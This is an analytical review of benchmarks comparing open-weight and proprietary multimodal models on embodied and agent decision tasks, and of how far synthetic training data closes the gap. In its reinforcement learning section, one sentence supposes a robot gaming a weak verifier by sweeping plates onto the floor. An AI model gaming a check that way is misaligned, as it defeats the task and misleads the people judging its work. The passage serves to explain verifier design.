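# Open and proprietary multimodal models on decision tasks: the performance gap and whether synthetic training data closes it

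## What is being compared: open and closed models, decision tasks and synthetic data

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or sound, as well as text. Early ones mostly described pictures or answered questions about them. Developers now also use multimodal models to decide which button to press on a screen, which object a robot should pick up, or whether a car should slow down. Some of these models are proprietary, which means that outsiders can use them only through the owner's product or programming interface. Others are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also known as parameters), run the models and train them further.

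The most capable models at any given date, called frontier models, have mostly been proprietary. The two questions here are how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones when the score depends on actions rather than answers, and how much of that gap a developer can close by training an open-weight model on synthetic data.

### Open source, open weights and closed models

"Open source" has a stricter meaning than its everyday use in AI suggests. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes Meta's Llama models as open-weight, for example, because they have restrictive licence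 terms and come without training code. A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded. The term, as defined in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), implies nothing about data, training code or licence.

Fully open multimodal models exist. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released the weights, training data and code for *Molmo2*, a family of image and video models, and built the data without copying from proprietary models. But only the 7-billion-parameter version is built on a fully open language model. The other two are built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

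Most comparisons labelled "open source" are really about open weights. The strongest downloadable models are rarely more open than that. Clark and colleagues observe that the best open-weight video models either were trained on the output of proprietary models or come without a disclosed training recipe. Researchers also need only a model's weights to fine-tune it, not its original training data. As a result, the term is used loosely. *PCA-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) marked Qwen-VL-Chat as "fully open-source", while *AMALIA-VL* (2026) places the Qwen family among models whose developers release the weights but keep the data private.

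*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system with a hidden procedure behind its interface, possibly with more than one language model and with processing steps before and after. Its score is therefore for the whole system, which its owner can change or withdraw. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can close an open model again once people have downloaded its weights. They see this as a governance problem, but it helps anyone who wants to repeat an experiment two years later.

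### Decision tasks and three ways to test them

In a decision task, the score depends on the action a model chooses or the state it brings about, not on a description of an image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, give a household example: a simulated robot must put all eight plates from the kitchen countertops into the cabinet. They treat such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard formalism with a forbidding name and fairly simple parts. The world is in some state *s*. The model receives an observation *o*, which reveals part of *s*, and picks an action *a* from an allowed set. A transition rule turns *s* and *a* into the next state, and a reward function judges the result. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.)

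In the kitchen, the goal is the instruction about the plates. The observation is the robot's camera picture, which shows one counter but not the inside of the closed cabinet or the counter behind the robot. The allowed actions are commands such as "grasp" and "put inside". The outcome is where the plates end up. Memory matters because a plate that was visible five moves ago may be missing from the current picture.

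Researchers can build quite different tests from this kitchen. In the simplest, which Chen and colleagues use, the model sees a single photograph of the counter and picks the best next action from a short list (open the cabinet, grasp a plate, wash a cup, leave the room). This format is quick to run and easy to mark, but the test ends with that choice, so a mistake never affects later steps. Luck also has a large effect on scores, because random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

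Alternatively, the model acts in a live simulator. It grasps a plate, receives a new picture, moves to the cabinet, finds it shut, opens it, and continues until all eight plates are inside or it runs out of moves. Errors can affect later steps, so the outcome depends partly on whether the model notices and repairs them.

The longest format is a complete workflow. Suppose some of the plates arrived broken and the household wants its money back. The agent (a model that acts and responds to the results) must find the receipt in an email account, read the insurance policy, fill in a claim on a clumsy website, respond when the shop writes about a partial refund halfway through, and ask the owner about anything the records leave unclear. The computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) are like this and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

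The same model can perform very differently across test formats because errors accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a model picks the right action 99% of the time, every step matters, and no error can be repaired. It would finish about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰) but about 5% of 300-step tasks (0.99³⁰⁰). These figures are not predictions, since real agents repair some errors and others don't prevent them from finishing the task. But a small difference in reliability that barely shows in a multiple-choice test can become a large one over hundreds of steps.

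Long tasks also require a choice about how to score unfinished work. Binary completion counts only tasks finished in full, so if the robot puts away seven plates and drops the eighth, it scores zero. A partial score with one checkpoint per plate gives it 87.5%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both measures for long desktop tasks, as the share of tasks with a perfect final score and the average fine-grained score over all tasks. The two can differ widely. The best system in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%. Binary completion is closer to what users care about, because they want to hand over a job without having to check it. The partial score separates systems that nearly succeed from systems that never get started, though it depends on how the test's designers chose and weighted the checkpoints.

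### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model worked examples and adjusts its parameters so that it reproduces them. For an input *x* and a target text *y*, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where θ stands for the parameters, yₜ for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and y₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before it. In plain terms, training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next piece of the example. In a decision task, *x* holds the goal and what the model has observed so far, and *y* holds the next action, often with some reasoning in front. A trajectory, the ordered record of one attempt, therefore supplies an example at every step. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning. One known difficulty is that flawless demonstrations never show how to recover from a mistake, and Liu and colleagues found that trajectories with recovered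 errors in them made for better agents.

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model known as the teacher. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a "cheaper" method in which developers keep the original prompts, replace the original answers with the teacher's, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the result. This method requires only the teacher's text, so developers can use a proprietary model to train an open-weight one. This complicates the comparison between them, because an open-weight model that matches its teacher shows that its developers can copy an ability cheaply, but not that they could have produced it alone.

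Reinforcement learning does not use worked examples. The model attempts the task, a verifier (a program or another model) judges whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more probable, so a teacher's ability does not limit the model. The method does need an environment that can run and reset many times. It also needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, because a batch of attempts that all receive zero reward provides no training signal. The verifier must also be hard to satisfy without doing the task. One that checks only whether the countertops are clear would give full reward to a robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor.

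### Four kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that programs or models produce. The term covers things that have little in common beyond their origin:

- Question-answer pairs about existing pictures or video. Clark and colleagues used one model to caption 200,000 videos scene by scene and another to write five questions and answers per video from the captions, which came to a million pairs.
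- Generated images. A program that draws a chart already holds the numbers in it, so correct answers come free. The Molmo2 training set includes 188,000 examples built on artificial charts, tables and documents.
- Generated trajectories. Liu and colleagues obtained some from scripts that solve one type of task and others from prompted models. Scripts were cheap but could not handle anything outside their type. Prompted models explored more, cost more and often failed. (Their third source, human demonstration, is not synthetic.)
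- Generated environments, with tasks and verifiers included. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six artificial applications, among them email, a calendar and marketplaces. The database resets after every attempt, so an agent can practise actions that would be irreversible on a real website.

One kind of synthetic data can be used to produce another. The *AgentOmnia* (2026) pipeline first builds environments and tasks, then runs models inside them to collect trajectories. Of the four kinds, environments take the most work to build well, but only they can keep producing new experience and grading it. *Fara-1.5* prioritizes environment diversity over data volume, treating more attempts in the same few environments as a poor substitute for new ones.

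### The share of the gap closed

Studies of synthetic data report their gains on different tests and different scales. A simple ratio makes them roughly comparable:

share of the gap closed = (tuned score − base score) / (frontier score − base score)

The base score is the open-weight model's result before the extra training, and the tuned score is its result afterwards. The frontier score is the result of the best proprietary model in the comparison. All three scores come from the same test. For example, if the base score is 40, the tuned score is 55 and the frontier score is 70, training gained 15 points of a 30-point gap, so it closed 50% of the gap.

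The formula comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which called it "performance gap recovered" and used it for a different problem, measuring how much of a strong model's ability emerges when a weaker model supplies its training labels. The upper reference point in that work was the same strong model trained on correct labels, which is a natural ceiling. A rival company's model is not a ceiling, because a tuned open-weight model can overtake it, and the share then exceeds 100%. If the base model already beats the frontier model, the ratio is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks this case as invalid for the original measure. When the two models start only a couple of points apart, ordinary noise can change the result greatly.

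Even in straightforward cases, the share of the gap closed can overstate how much training improved a model's decisions. A base model may score near zero because it writes its actions in the wrong format, not because it chooses badly. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem. Before fine-tuning, their open models could rarely follow the instructions in the prompt and succeeded at 0% of tasks. Suppose that such a model would score 30 if someone corrected its formatting, that it scores 40 after training, and that the frontier model scores 60. Of the 40 points gained, 30 come from correct formatting alone. By the formula, training closes 67% of the gap, but measured from 30 it closes only 33%.

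The share of the gap closed also falls when a better proprietary model is released. If a new one scores 85 on the invented test above, the tuned model's 55 points close 33% of the gap instead of 50%. Such improvements can come quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a rise from 28% to 80% in ten months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Any reported share should therefore include the date and the name of the frontier model.

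I think the last weakness, unequal treatment, is the most serious in the whole literature. Researchers usually fine-tune the open-weight model on data made for the test but only prompt the proprietary model, as Liu and colleagues did. If training on the same data would have raised the frontier model's score from 70 to 80, the share of the gap closed in the invented example would fall from 50% to 37.5%. The usual comparison is still useful for deciding whether a specialised open model can replace a general proprietary one, but it does not establish that the two are equally capable.

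### Harness, step limit and scoring rule

A model cannot click or grasp anything by itself. It needs a harness, the software that supplies its observations and tools and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness. The harness determines what the model sees at each step, how much of the past stays in view, what happens after a malformed command and when to stop, all of which affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the model's own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests.

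Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. In one coding test they cite, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a shared harness, while changing only the harness moved one model's score by 9.5 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, which ran three open-weight models through three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, changing the harness mainly affected cost. Harnesses also agree on the ranking of models more closely on some tests than on others, so a stable ranking can't be assumed in advance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this agreement and found values from 0.151 on a test of web tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty around the low figure.

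Step limits can also distort a comparison, though less visibly. Liu and colleagues allow 100 rounds in the household simulator and 20 on websites. If the eight plates need 24 actions and the limit is 20, every model fails, and the results don't distinguish good models from bad ones. Tools matter too. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent run typed commands on a desktop test where the main official baselines typically only click and type on the screen. Comparing one model's partial score with another's binary completion score can also create or hide a gap without any change in how the models behave.

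Even when all three conditions are matched, evaluators must still choose a harness. A shared, minimal harness isolates the model's contribution. Using the best harness available for each model is closer to what a customer would run, but it may favour proprietary models whose owners built the model and harness together. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

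## PCA-Bench: a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reaches GPT-4V

OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in autumn 2023. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-Modal Large Language Model*, tested its ability to choose actions on PCA-EVAL, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions about driving, household robots and the video game Minecraft. GPT-4V picked the right action 74% of the time, compared with 48% for MMICL, the best open model tested.

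In February 2024 Chen and colleagues followed up with a larger test, PCA-Bench, and a machine-generated training set. They reported that training on this set brought one open 7-billion-parameter model level with GPT-4V and closed most of the gap for another. Few early studies claim so plainly that synthetic data lets open models match proprietary ones.

### GPT-4 with vision tools

The 2023 study also tested whether a model needs to see the image. Its HOLMES system gives a text-only language model tools instead. In a highway scene, for example, the model calls a traffic-sign detector and then an object detector, and neither finds anything. A captioning program then describes a long, empty highway, and the model chooses to keep driving. In the household and Minecraft scenes, the simulator can list what is nearby or what the agent is carrying.

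GPT-4 with these tools scored 0.71, close to GPT-4V's 0.74. It did better on driving tasks (0.82 against 0.78), where a specialised sign detector helped, and worse on household tasks (0.56 against 0.67). Turning a picture into text loses information about where things are. In one street scene, the object detector counted 14 cars, so GPT-4 chose to slow down. GPT-4V saw that the traffic was moving smoothly and chose to keep driving.

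I think comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4 is more useful for explaining why open models trailed. Using the same tools, ChatGPT scored 0.51 for its actions, 20 points below GPT-4. Their perception scores were closer (0.80 against 0.88), so most of the difference in actions must have come from what each language model did with the information. This suggests that the open multimodal models of 2023 were weak in knowledge and reasoning as well as visual skill. InstructBLIP, one of the open models tested, was built on the open language model Vicuna, and Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna could not operate the HOLMES tools at all.

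### The test items and their scores

PCA-Bench keeps the three domains of the 2023 test. The driving items use photographs of real streets, the household items use pictures from a simulated home called ALFRED, and the game items use scenes from Minecraft. Human annotators wrote the test questions, and the public dataset contains 808 of them.

Each item has an image, a question, a list of candidate actions, the correct answer, a reason for that answer, and one or more key concepts. In one Minecraft item, the goal is to harvest beef with an iron sword. The candidate actions are to find a cow, kill a cow, craft an iron sword, find iron ore or craft an iron ingot. The correct answer is to craft the sword, because there is a cow nearby and the player has two ingots and two sticks but no sword. Those facts are the key concepts. The prompt lists the player's inventory in words, so the model needs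 the image mainly to see the cow.

GPT-4 grades each response with three scores of 0 or 1. The perception score is 1 if the response mentions at least one key concept, the cognition score is 1 if its reasoning is correct when judged against the reference reason, and the action score is 1 if it picks the right action. To check the grading, Chen and colleagues had three people score 300 responses and measured their agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.71 on perception, 0.82 on cognition and 0.94 on action, so the action score is the most reliable. The best open grader they tried, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, reached only 0.60 on action, which is poor because grading the action is largely a matter of checking whether two choices match.

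The table gives the action scores of five models before any training on the new data. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat-Plus are proprietary. LLaVA-1.5, which comes in two sizes, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat are open-weight.

| Model | Driving | Household | Minecraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-Plus | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
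| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 7B | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The proprietary Qwen-VL-Chat-Plus did no better than the larger LLaVA, so the gap was between GPT-4V and all the other models. It was widest in Minecraft, where Qwen-VL-Chat scored about as well as random guessing among four options. The household scores again suggest that the gap came from reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 7B nearly matched GPT-4V on perception there (0.92 against 0.96) but trailed it by 18 points on both cognition and action.

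The ranking of open models changed between the two tests. MMICL was the best of them in 2023, with 0.48, but scored 0.36 on the larger test, near the bottom. The drop is too large to be sampling noise, and the 2024 paper does not explain it.

### Embodied Instruction Evolution

Writing such items by hand is slow. The group's method for generating them automatically, Embodied Instruction Evolution, has four steps, which the beef task can illustrate.

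1. The researchers set up a programmable interface to the game. It includes a template with blanks for the details of a scene, from which the game can build that scene and produce an image.
2. They show ChatGPT some sample tasks and ask it for more. Suppose one of these "seed" tasks is to harvest beef with an iron sword.
3. ChatGPT splits the task into subtasks and puts them in order. The player must collect wood before making a stick, collect ore before making ingots, and have both materials before crafting the sword. ChatGPT then fills in a template for each subtask. For "craft an iron sword", it might ask for a cow in view and put two ingots and a stick in the inventory.
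4. The game builds the scenes and produces the images. If ChatGPT has named a creature that doesn't exist or asked for an impossible item, the game cannot build the scene, and the program throws that template away.

The beef task has seven subtasks, so a single seed can produce several training items, each with its own picture.

A teacher model can produce useful training data for decisions that it often gets wrong itself. ChatGPT, the teacher here, chose the right Minecraft action only 36% of the time when it played the HOLMES role in the 2023 study, but generating an item is easier than solving one. An advantage of simulated worlds is that the pipeline can start from a subtask and build a scene to suit it, so ChatGPT never has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar scene.

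However, the filter in the last step only removes scenes that the game cannot build, so scenes in which the listed answer is wrong can get through. For example, if ChatGPT leaves a stick out of the inventory, the game will still produce a picture, even though the player can't craft the sword.

Driving had no simulator, so the researchers instead collected real traffic photographs and asked GPT-4V to write tasks based on them. In this domain, the open models were therefore trained on material written by the model they were meant to match, which is close to ordinary distillation.

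### The gain from 7,510 examples

The method produced 7,510 training examples across the three domains. Chen and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning, with five passes through the data in batches of 20, or roughly 1,900 updates. They fine-tuned the LLaVA and Qwen models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where B and A are thin trained matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. Here B and A had a rank of 8, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix meant training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

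The average action score rose by 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and by 0.19 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Added to the scores in the table, these gains put LLaVA at 0.69 and Qwen-VL-Chat at 0.63, with GPT-4V at 0.68. The shares of the gap closed are:

- LLaVA-1.5 7B: 0.24 / (0.68 − 0.45) ≈ 104%
- Qwen-VL-Chat: 0.19 / (0.68 − 0.44) ≈ 79%

The untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaVA beat the untuned 7-billion-parameter one by 8 points. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a few thousand targeted examples raised its score by three times as much.

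The 104% figure is evidence, at most, that the fine-tuned model is level with GPT-4V. Rounding alone could move the figure anywhere between about 98% and 111%. Sampling error is larger still, since a score near 0.68 on 808 questions has a 95% margin of about 0.03 in either direction.

They also do not quite match the paper's headline. The abstract reports that tuned open models occasionally surpass GPT-4V, by "+3% in decision accuracy", while the average gain puts LLaVA-1.5 7B only one point ahead. The 3% may come from a single domain or from another model. The group also tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B and MMICL, and the charts show improvement in every domain for all four models, but the text does not attach the 3% to any of them. (The abstract of the 2023 study has a "+3%" too, which is an unrelated figure: GPT-4V's lead over GPT-4 with tools.)

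### Familiar tasks and an untuned rival

The training and test sets share no images, but they cover the same three domains, use the same question format and, in Minecraft, follow the same crafting rules. A model that has seen hundreds of generated examples can learn that ingots come before swords and apply the rule to a new picture. That knowledge is useful, but much narrower than the general ability that let GPT-4V score 0.68 without such training. The study has no out-of-distribution test, so it does not show whether the gains carry over to a fourth domain.

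Some of the gain may come from learning the conventions of the test rather than knowledge of the domain. In one household item, the goal is to wash a cup, no cup is in view, and the choices include finding the cup, finding the sponge and finding a sink. The official answer is to find the cup, though a sensible person might start with the sink, and the annotator's own explanation ends by recommending the sink. A fine-tuned model can learn the preferred order from its training examples, whereas GPT-4V has to guess it.

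This makes the unequal treatment of GPT-4V and the fine-tuned models more serious than usual. The researchers gave GPT-4V the simplest kind of prompt, without worked examples, and did not fine-tune it. If training on the same data had raised GPT-4V's score by 5 points, to 0.73, LLaVA would have closed 86% of the gap instead of 104%. I expect training would have helped GPT-4V at least that much, given how much the other models gained, but the study did not test this.

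The standard training examples include a written chain of reasoning before the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the reasoning and trained on the answers alone, action scores changed relatively little, and the benefit of including it was not consistent across models. They suggest that the questions may not need several steps of reasoning, that the generated reasoning is noisy, and that the open models' early training on short image captions may have left their reasoning poorly connected to the images. The result fits the view that fine-tuning mostly taught the models which action goes with which situation.

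PCA-Bench acknowledges that some generated examples contain errors of perception or reasoning, but states that these "do not influence the overall performance". It does not report a comparison with a cleaned training set, which weakens the claim. The claim is plausible for the action score, because faulty reasoning can do little damage if the reasoning hardly matters to that score, though wrong answers could do more.

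### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well on multiple-choice questions by luck. One that fails to detect snow on the road may still choose to slow down, because slowing down is usually safe. One that favours option A will do well if A is often correct. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the genuine PCA score, which counts an item only if perception, cognition and action are all correct. For every model, the average genuine PCA score was more than 10 points below the action score. Even GPT-4V would score below 0.58 on this measure.

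In the published results, Qwen-VL-Chat chose the right action on 62% of driving items before tuning but reasoned correctly on only 36%. So on at least 26% of the items, it chose the right action even though the grader marked its reasoning wrong. Those items make up more than two-fifths of its correct driving decisions.

The genuine score has a weakness too, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice. A terse model could also lose marks for leaving out something it noticed. The genuine score would still have been a better basis for comparing the tuned models with GPT-4V. The paper reports the tuned models' main gains as action scores, along with improvements in perception and cognition.

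### Later models and longer tasks

It is unclear whether anyone has rerun PCA-Bench with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The public dataset dates from February 2024, and its leaderboard app is inactive. When a user complained about the app in a forum thread (zhiminy, in *This is actually not a leaderboard*), the maintainers replied that the real rankings were in an online spreadsheet. A rerun would be hard to interpret because the questions have been public long enough that newer models may have been trained on them.

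By 2025, a large open-weight model could match a well-known proprietary one on a similar test. *Static and Plugged* (2025), which also tests embodied skills without a live simulator, reports scores of 60.8 for the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A year later, the newest proprietary models were ahead again on a different test. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) reports 57.7 for GPT-5.5 on its offline questions and 49.9 for Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model the researchers ran locally. Humans scored 85.9.

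The most important limit of PCA-Bench is its single-choice format. Picking "craft an iron sword" from a list is much easier than making the sword, which requires the model to think of the action unprompted, carry it out and notice if it has failed. The researchers hope to add environments in which models keep getting feedback. *Embodied-BenchForge* also ran models in an interactive simulator, where several smaller ones completed almost none of the tasks despite answering questions with moderate accuracy.

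Performance can fall even without a long sequence of actions. In *ROSE*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) kept the picture the same and changed only the task. In one kind of task, the model counted the odd items in a scene. In another, it had to act on the odd items in a given region by giving their coordinates. Nine recent models scored up to 44.5 points lower on the second kind, while people scored 98.8%. A tuned LLaVA that matches GPT-4V at choosing from a list might therefore still be far behind it in a live environment, the setting VisualAgentBench used later in 2024.

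## VisualAgentBench: the gap that remains when models must act step by step

VisualAgentBench asks models to complete whole tasks in five live environments, whereas PCA-Bench asks for a single choice. Liu and colleagues released it in August 2024 with 4,482 training trajectories. The best open-weight model completed 16.0% of the tasks after training on these, while OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 36.2% with prompting alone. The conference version (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a ninth open model to the preprint's eight, but the best one is the same.

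### Five live environments

VisualAgentBench has 746 tasks. In the household simulator, the agent might have to move four beer bottles from a countertop to the fridge. It can hold only one object at a time, so it must grasp a bottle, find the fridge, open it, put the bottle inside and go back for the next one. It can choose from 20 commands and has up to 100 rounds, and the task counts as a success only if every goal condition holds at the end.

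In each Minecraft task, the agent must obtain a particular item. When the item is a cake, the agent starts with three buckets and 64 logs, near some wheat, sugar cane, cows and chickens. It can look up recipes, and it passes physical work such as "chop down the tree" to a smaller model, Steve-1, which controls the character.

The Android tasks run on a virtual phone with eight apps. In one, the agent must check the default browser and change it to Firefox. The web tasks use working copies of five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map. Liu and colleagues took 165 of these tasks from an older test, WebArena, and corrected the answers or marking rules in nearly 40 of them.

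For the page-style tasks, the researchers broke one rule in a website's CSS, the code that sets a page's layout and colours. The agent sees the broken page beside the intended one, edits a rule and looks at the result, repeating this until the pages match or ten rounds have passed.

Outside the page-style tasks, a model receives the text of earlier rounds but only the latest image, to save money. If a fridge appeared in an earlier image and the model's text did not mention it, the model may have to search for it again.

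### Programs, prompted models and people

Liu and colleagues used three methods to collect successful attempts for training. One was to write a solver program for each type of task. In the household simulator, the program split a goal into subgoals, such as getting one bottle into the fridge, and worked through them in order. It succeeded on 785 of 901 training tasks. For the websites, five of the researchers wrote scripts for about 40 task templates and filled in details such as product names and prices, which produced 1,186 trajectories.

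For Minecraft, VisualAgentBench collected training data by letting GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o play and keeping the successful attempts. When GPT-4o attempted a harder task, it could also consult a memory of how to do simpler ones, such as collecting a stick. The two models produced 382 successes from 1,108 tasks. GPT-4o also supplied the page-style trajectories. Training in these two environments is therefore a form of distillation, and GPT-4o is both a teacher and the model that the trained models are compared with.

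People recorded most of the Android trajectories because many apps require a logged-in account and the code behind an Android screen is harder for a script to use than a web page's.

Programs were the cheapest source and prompted models the most expensive, because the researchers paid for failed attempts too. People can handle the widest range of tasks, while a program can handle only the templates its author had in mind. Prompted models have an advantage over both because they make mistakes and correct them as they go. A solver program rarely does this, and quality control usually discourages it in human annotators.

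Practical obstacles often determined the choice. The household simulator needs an expensive graphics card, so few annotators could have run it, and using GPT-4o for its long tasks would have been costly. On the websites, prompted models succeeded less than 20% of the time, and annotators struggled with the unfamiliar layouts.

### GPT-4o stays ahead after training

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each open model on the combined data from all five environments. InternVL-2, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, scored highest among them with 16.0%, just ahead of Qwen2-VL with 15.6%. The nine open models averaged 10.6% and the nine proprietary ones 21.8%.

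Being proprietary was no guarantee of a good score. Gemini 1.0 Pro managed 6.3% and Qwen-VL-Max 2.7%, so the wide gap is between the open models and the best proprietary ones. (Liu and colleagues write that InternVL-2 beat Gemini 1.0 Pro in every environment, but their own results have it losing on Android, by 3.4% to 11.8%.)

LLaVA-1.5 did much worse here than in PCA-Bench, where a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version matched GPT-4V. In VisualAgentBench, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter version scored 7.7%, against 31.7% for GPT-4V. The test format may explain the difference, but so may the training data, which also differed between the two studies. The results are still consistent with the view that imitation teaches a model to choose the right action in a familiar scene more easily than to complete a whole task.

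The open models trained on trajectories from these environments, while GPT-4o had only a few worked examples in its prompt. This difference should have helped the open models, so it cannot explain why they trailed.

The open models scored 0% in preliminary trials before training, so training closed 16.0 / 36.2, or 44%, of the gap. Starting from zero inflates this figure, because it counts any gain from correct formatting as better decisions. If InternVL-2 would have scored 5% with its formatting corrected, training closed 35% of the gap, and if it would have scored 10%, only 23%.

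*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, expanded the Android part of the test to 138 tasks and did obtain scores for untrained open multimodal models, which ranged from 0.7% to 3.6%. For CogVLM2, the share of commands that changed anything on the screen rose from 18% before training to 86% afterwards, so much of its early trouble may have been in issuing commands that worked. But 85% of Qwen2-VL's commands already had an effect before training, when it completed only 3.6% of tasks, so its main problem was choosing the right action. On phones, at least, the true base was probably low, and the 44% may be only moderately inflated.

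### Results by environment and data source

The table lists the results for InternVL-2 and GPT-4o in each environment, along with the main source of training data. As before, the share of the gap closed is calculated assuming a base of zero.

| Environment | Main source of trajectories | Number | InternVL-2 | GPT-4o | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Solver programs | 872 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 39% |
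| Minecraft | Prompted GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 382 | 28.4% | 55.2% | 51% |
| Android | People | 1,213 | 3.4% | 31.9% | 11% |
| Websites | Solver programs | 1,186 | 7.9% | 18.2% | 43% |
| Page style | Prompted GPT-4o | 829 | 24.2% | 34.5% | 70% |

Training closed the largest share of the gap where a prompted model supplied the data and the smallest where people supplied it. The number of trajectories does not explain this, since Minecraft had the fewest and Android the most. At face value, the table suggests that a strong model's attempts make the best training data, perhaps because they include trial and error.

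However, each environment had one main source, so the effect of the source is hard to separate from that of the environment. The page-style tasks are short, and the agent has only four tools. The researchers also included the page-style data three times in the training mix because the open models needed more practice with its format.

The page-style agent also gets a sentence or two in which a person describes what needs to change. Without this description, GPT-4o's score fell from 34.5% to 24.2% and GPT-4V's from 29.1% to 2.4%. Liu and colleagues did not report the same test for the open models, so the 70% share applies only when someone has already spotted the difference between the two pages. The share also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 38.2% when it acted without first writing out its reasoning, which would lower the share to 63%.

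The Android result looks even less like a fair test of human demonstrations. Liu and colleagues wrote the test tasks for eight apps but drew the training tasks from 18 common ones. For AndroidLab, Xu and colleagues instead used 726 trajectories from the apps in the test, again largely the work of human annotators. Qwen2-VL then reached 18.1%, compared with 5.9% in VisualAgentBench, while GPT-4o's score was almost the same in both tests. If the base is again taken as zero, training closed 58% of the gap for Qwen2-VL instead of 18%, with fewer and better-matched trajectories. (The AndroidLab models also trained on phone tasks alone, and each task started inside the right app, so the match between apps may not account for the whole improvement.)

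Some of the shares are based on very few tasks. InternVL-2 completed four of the 119 Android tasks, and 13 of the 165 web tasks against GPT-4o's 30. The automatic marking of the web tasks is also unreliable. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people check the runs of a much newer model, GPT-5.5, on the same 165 tasks. Their corrections raised its score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points (9 to 14 tasks), depending on the set-up. Errors on that scale in 2024 could have substantially changed the 43% for websites.

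### Unfinished tasks and repeated mistakes

InternVL-2 often made partial progress on tasks. In the household simulator, it achieved 41.6% of the subgoals, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o. Its subgoal score was two-thirds of GPT-4o's, but its task completion rate was less than two-fifths of GPT-4o's, so much of the household gap comes from failing to finish tasks.

Liu and colleagues examined about 20 failed attempts per environment for both InternVL-2 and GPT-4o. InternVL-2 almost never wrote an invalid command, so training had solved the formatting problem. It failed by getting stuck in loops, running out of rounds or marking the task complete too early. In Minecraft, loops accounted for 76% of its failures, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's.

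One of these loops began with a request for a wooden shovel, which takes two sticks and a plank. InternVL-2 had looked up the recipe, but its plan also included an unnecessary iron pickaxe and iron axe. It chopped down a tree, turned the log into four planks and used them all on a crafting table, which left none for the sticks. It then tried to get sticks by chopping down trees, which yields only logs. Ten rounds later it was still trying, with 13 logs in its inventory, any one of which would have made enough planks for the shovel and its sticks.

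GPT-4o also got stuck in loops. In one web task and one Android task, it kept typing the same text even though the first attempt had worked. Loops were its most common failure in both environments.

### Recovery examples in the training data

Liu and colleagues added mistakes that the agent then corrects to some of the training data. In the household simulator, they edited the solver program's trajectories so that the agent tries to put an object into a closed container, receives an error message, opens the container and tries again.

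For the page-style tasks, VisualAgentBench retried cases that GPT-4o had failed, this time telling it which rule to edit. When GPT-4o then succeeded, VisualAgentBench joined the failed attempt to the successful one, making a single trajectory in which the agent goes wrong and later finds the answer. Because GPT-4o was given a hint, the example may teach a model to change course without teaching it how to find the right rule.

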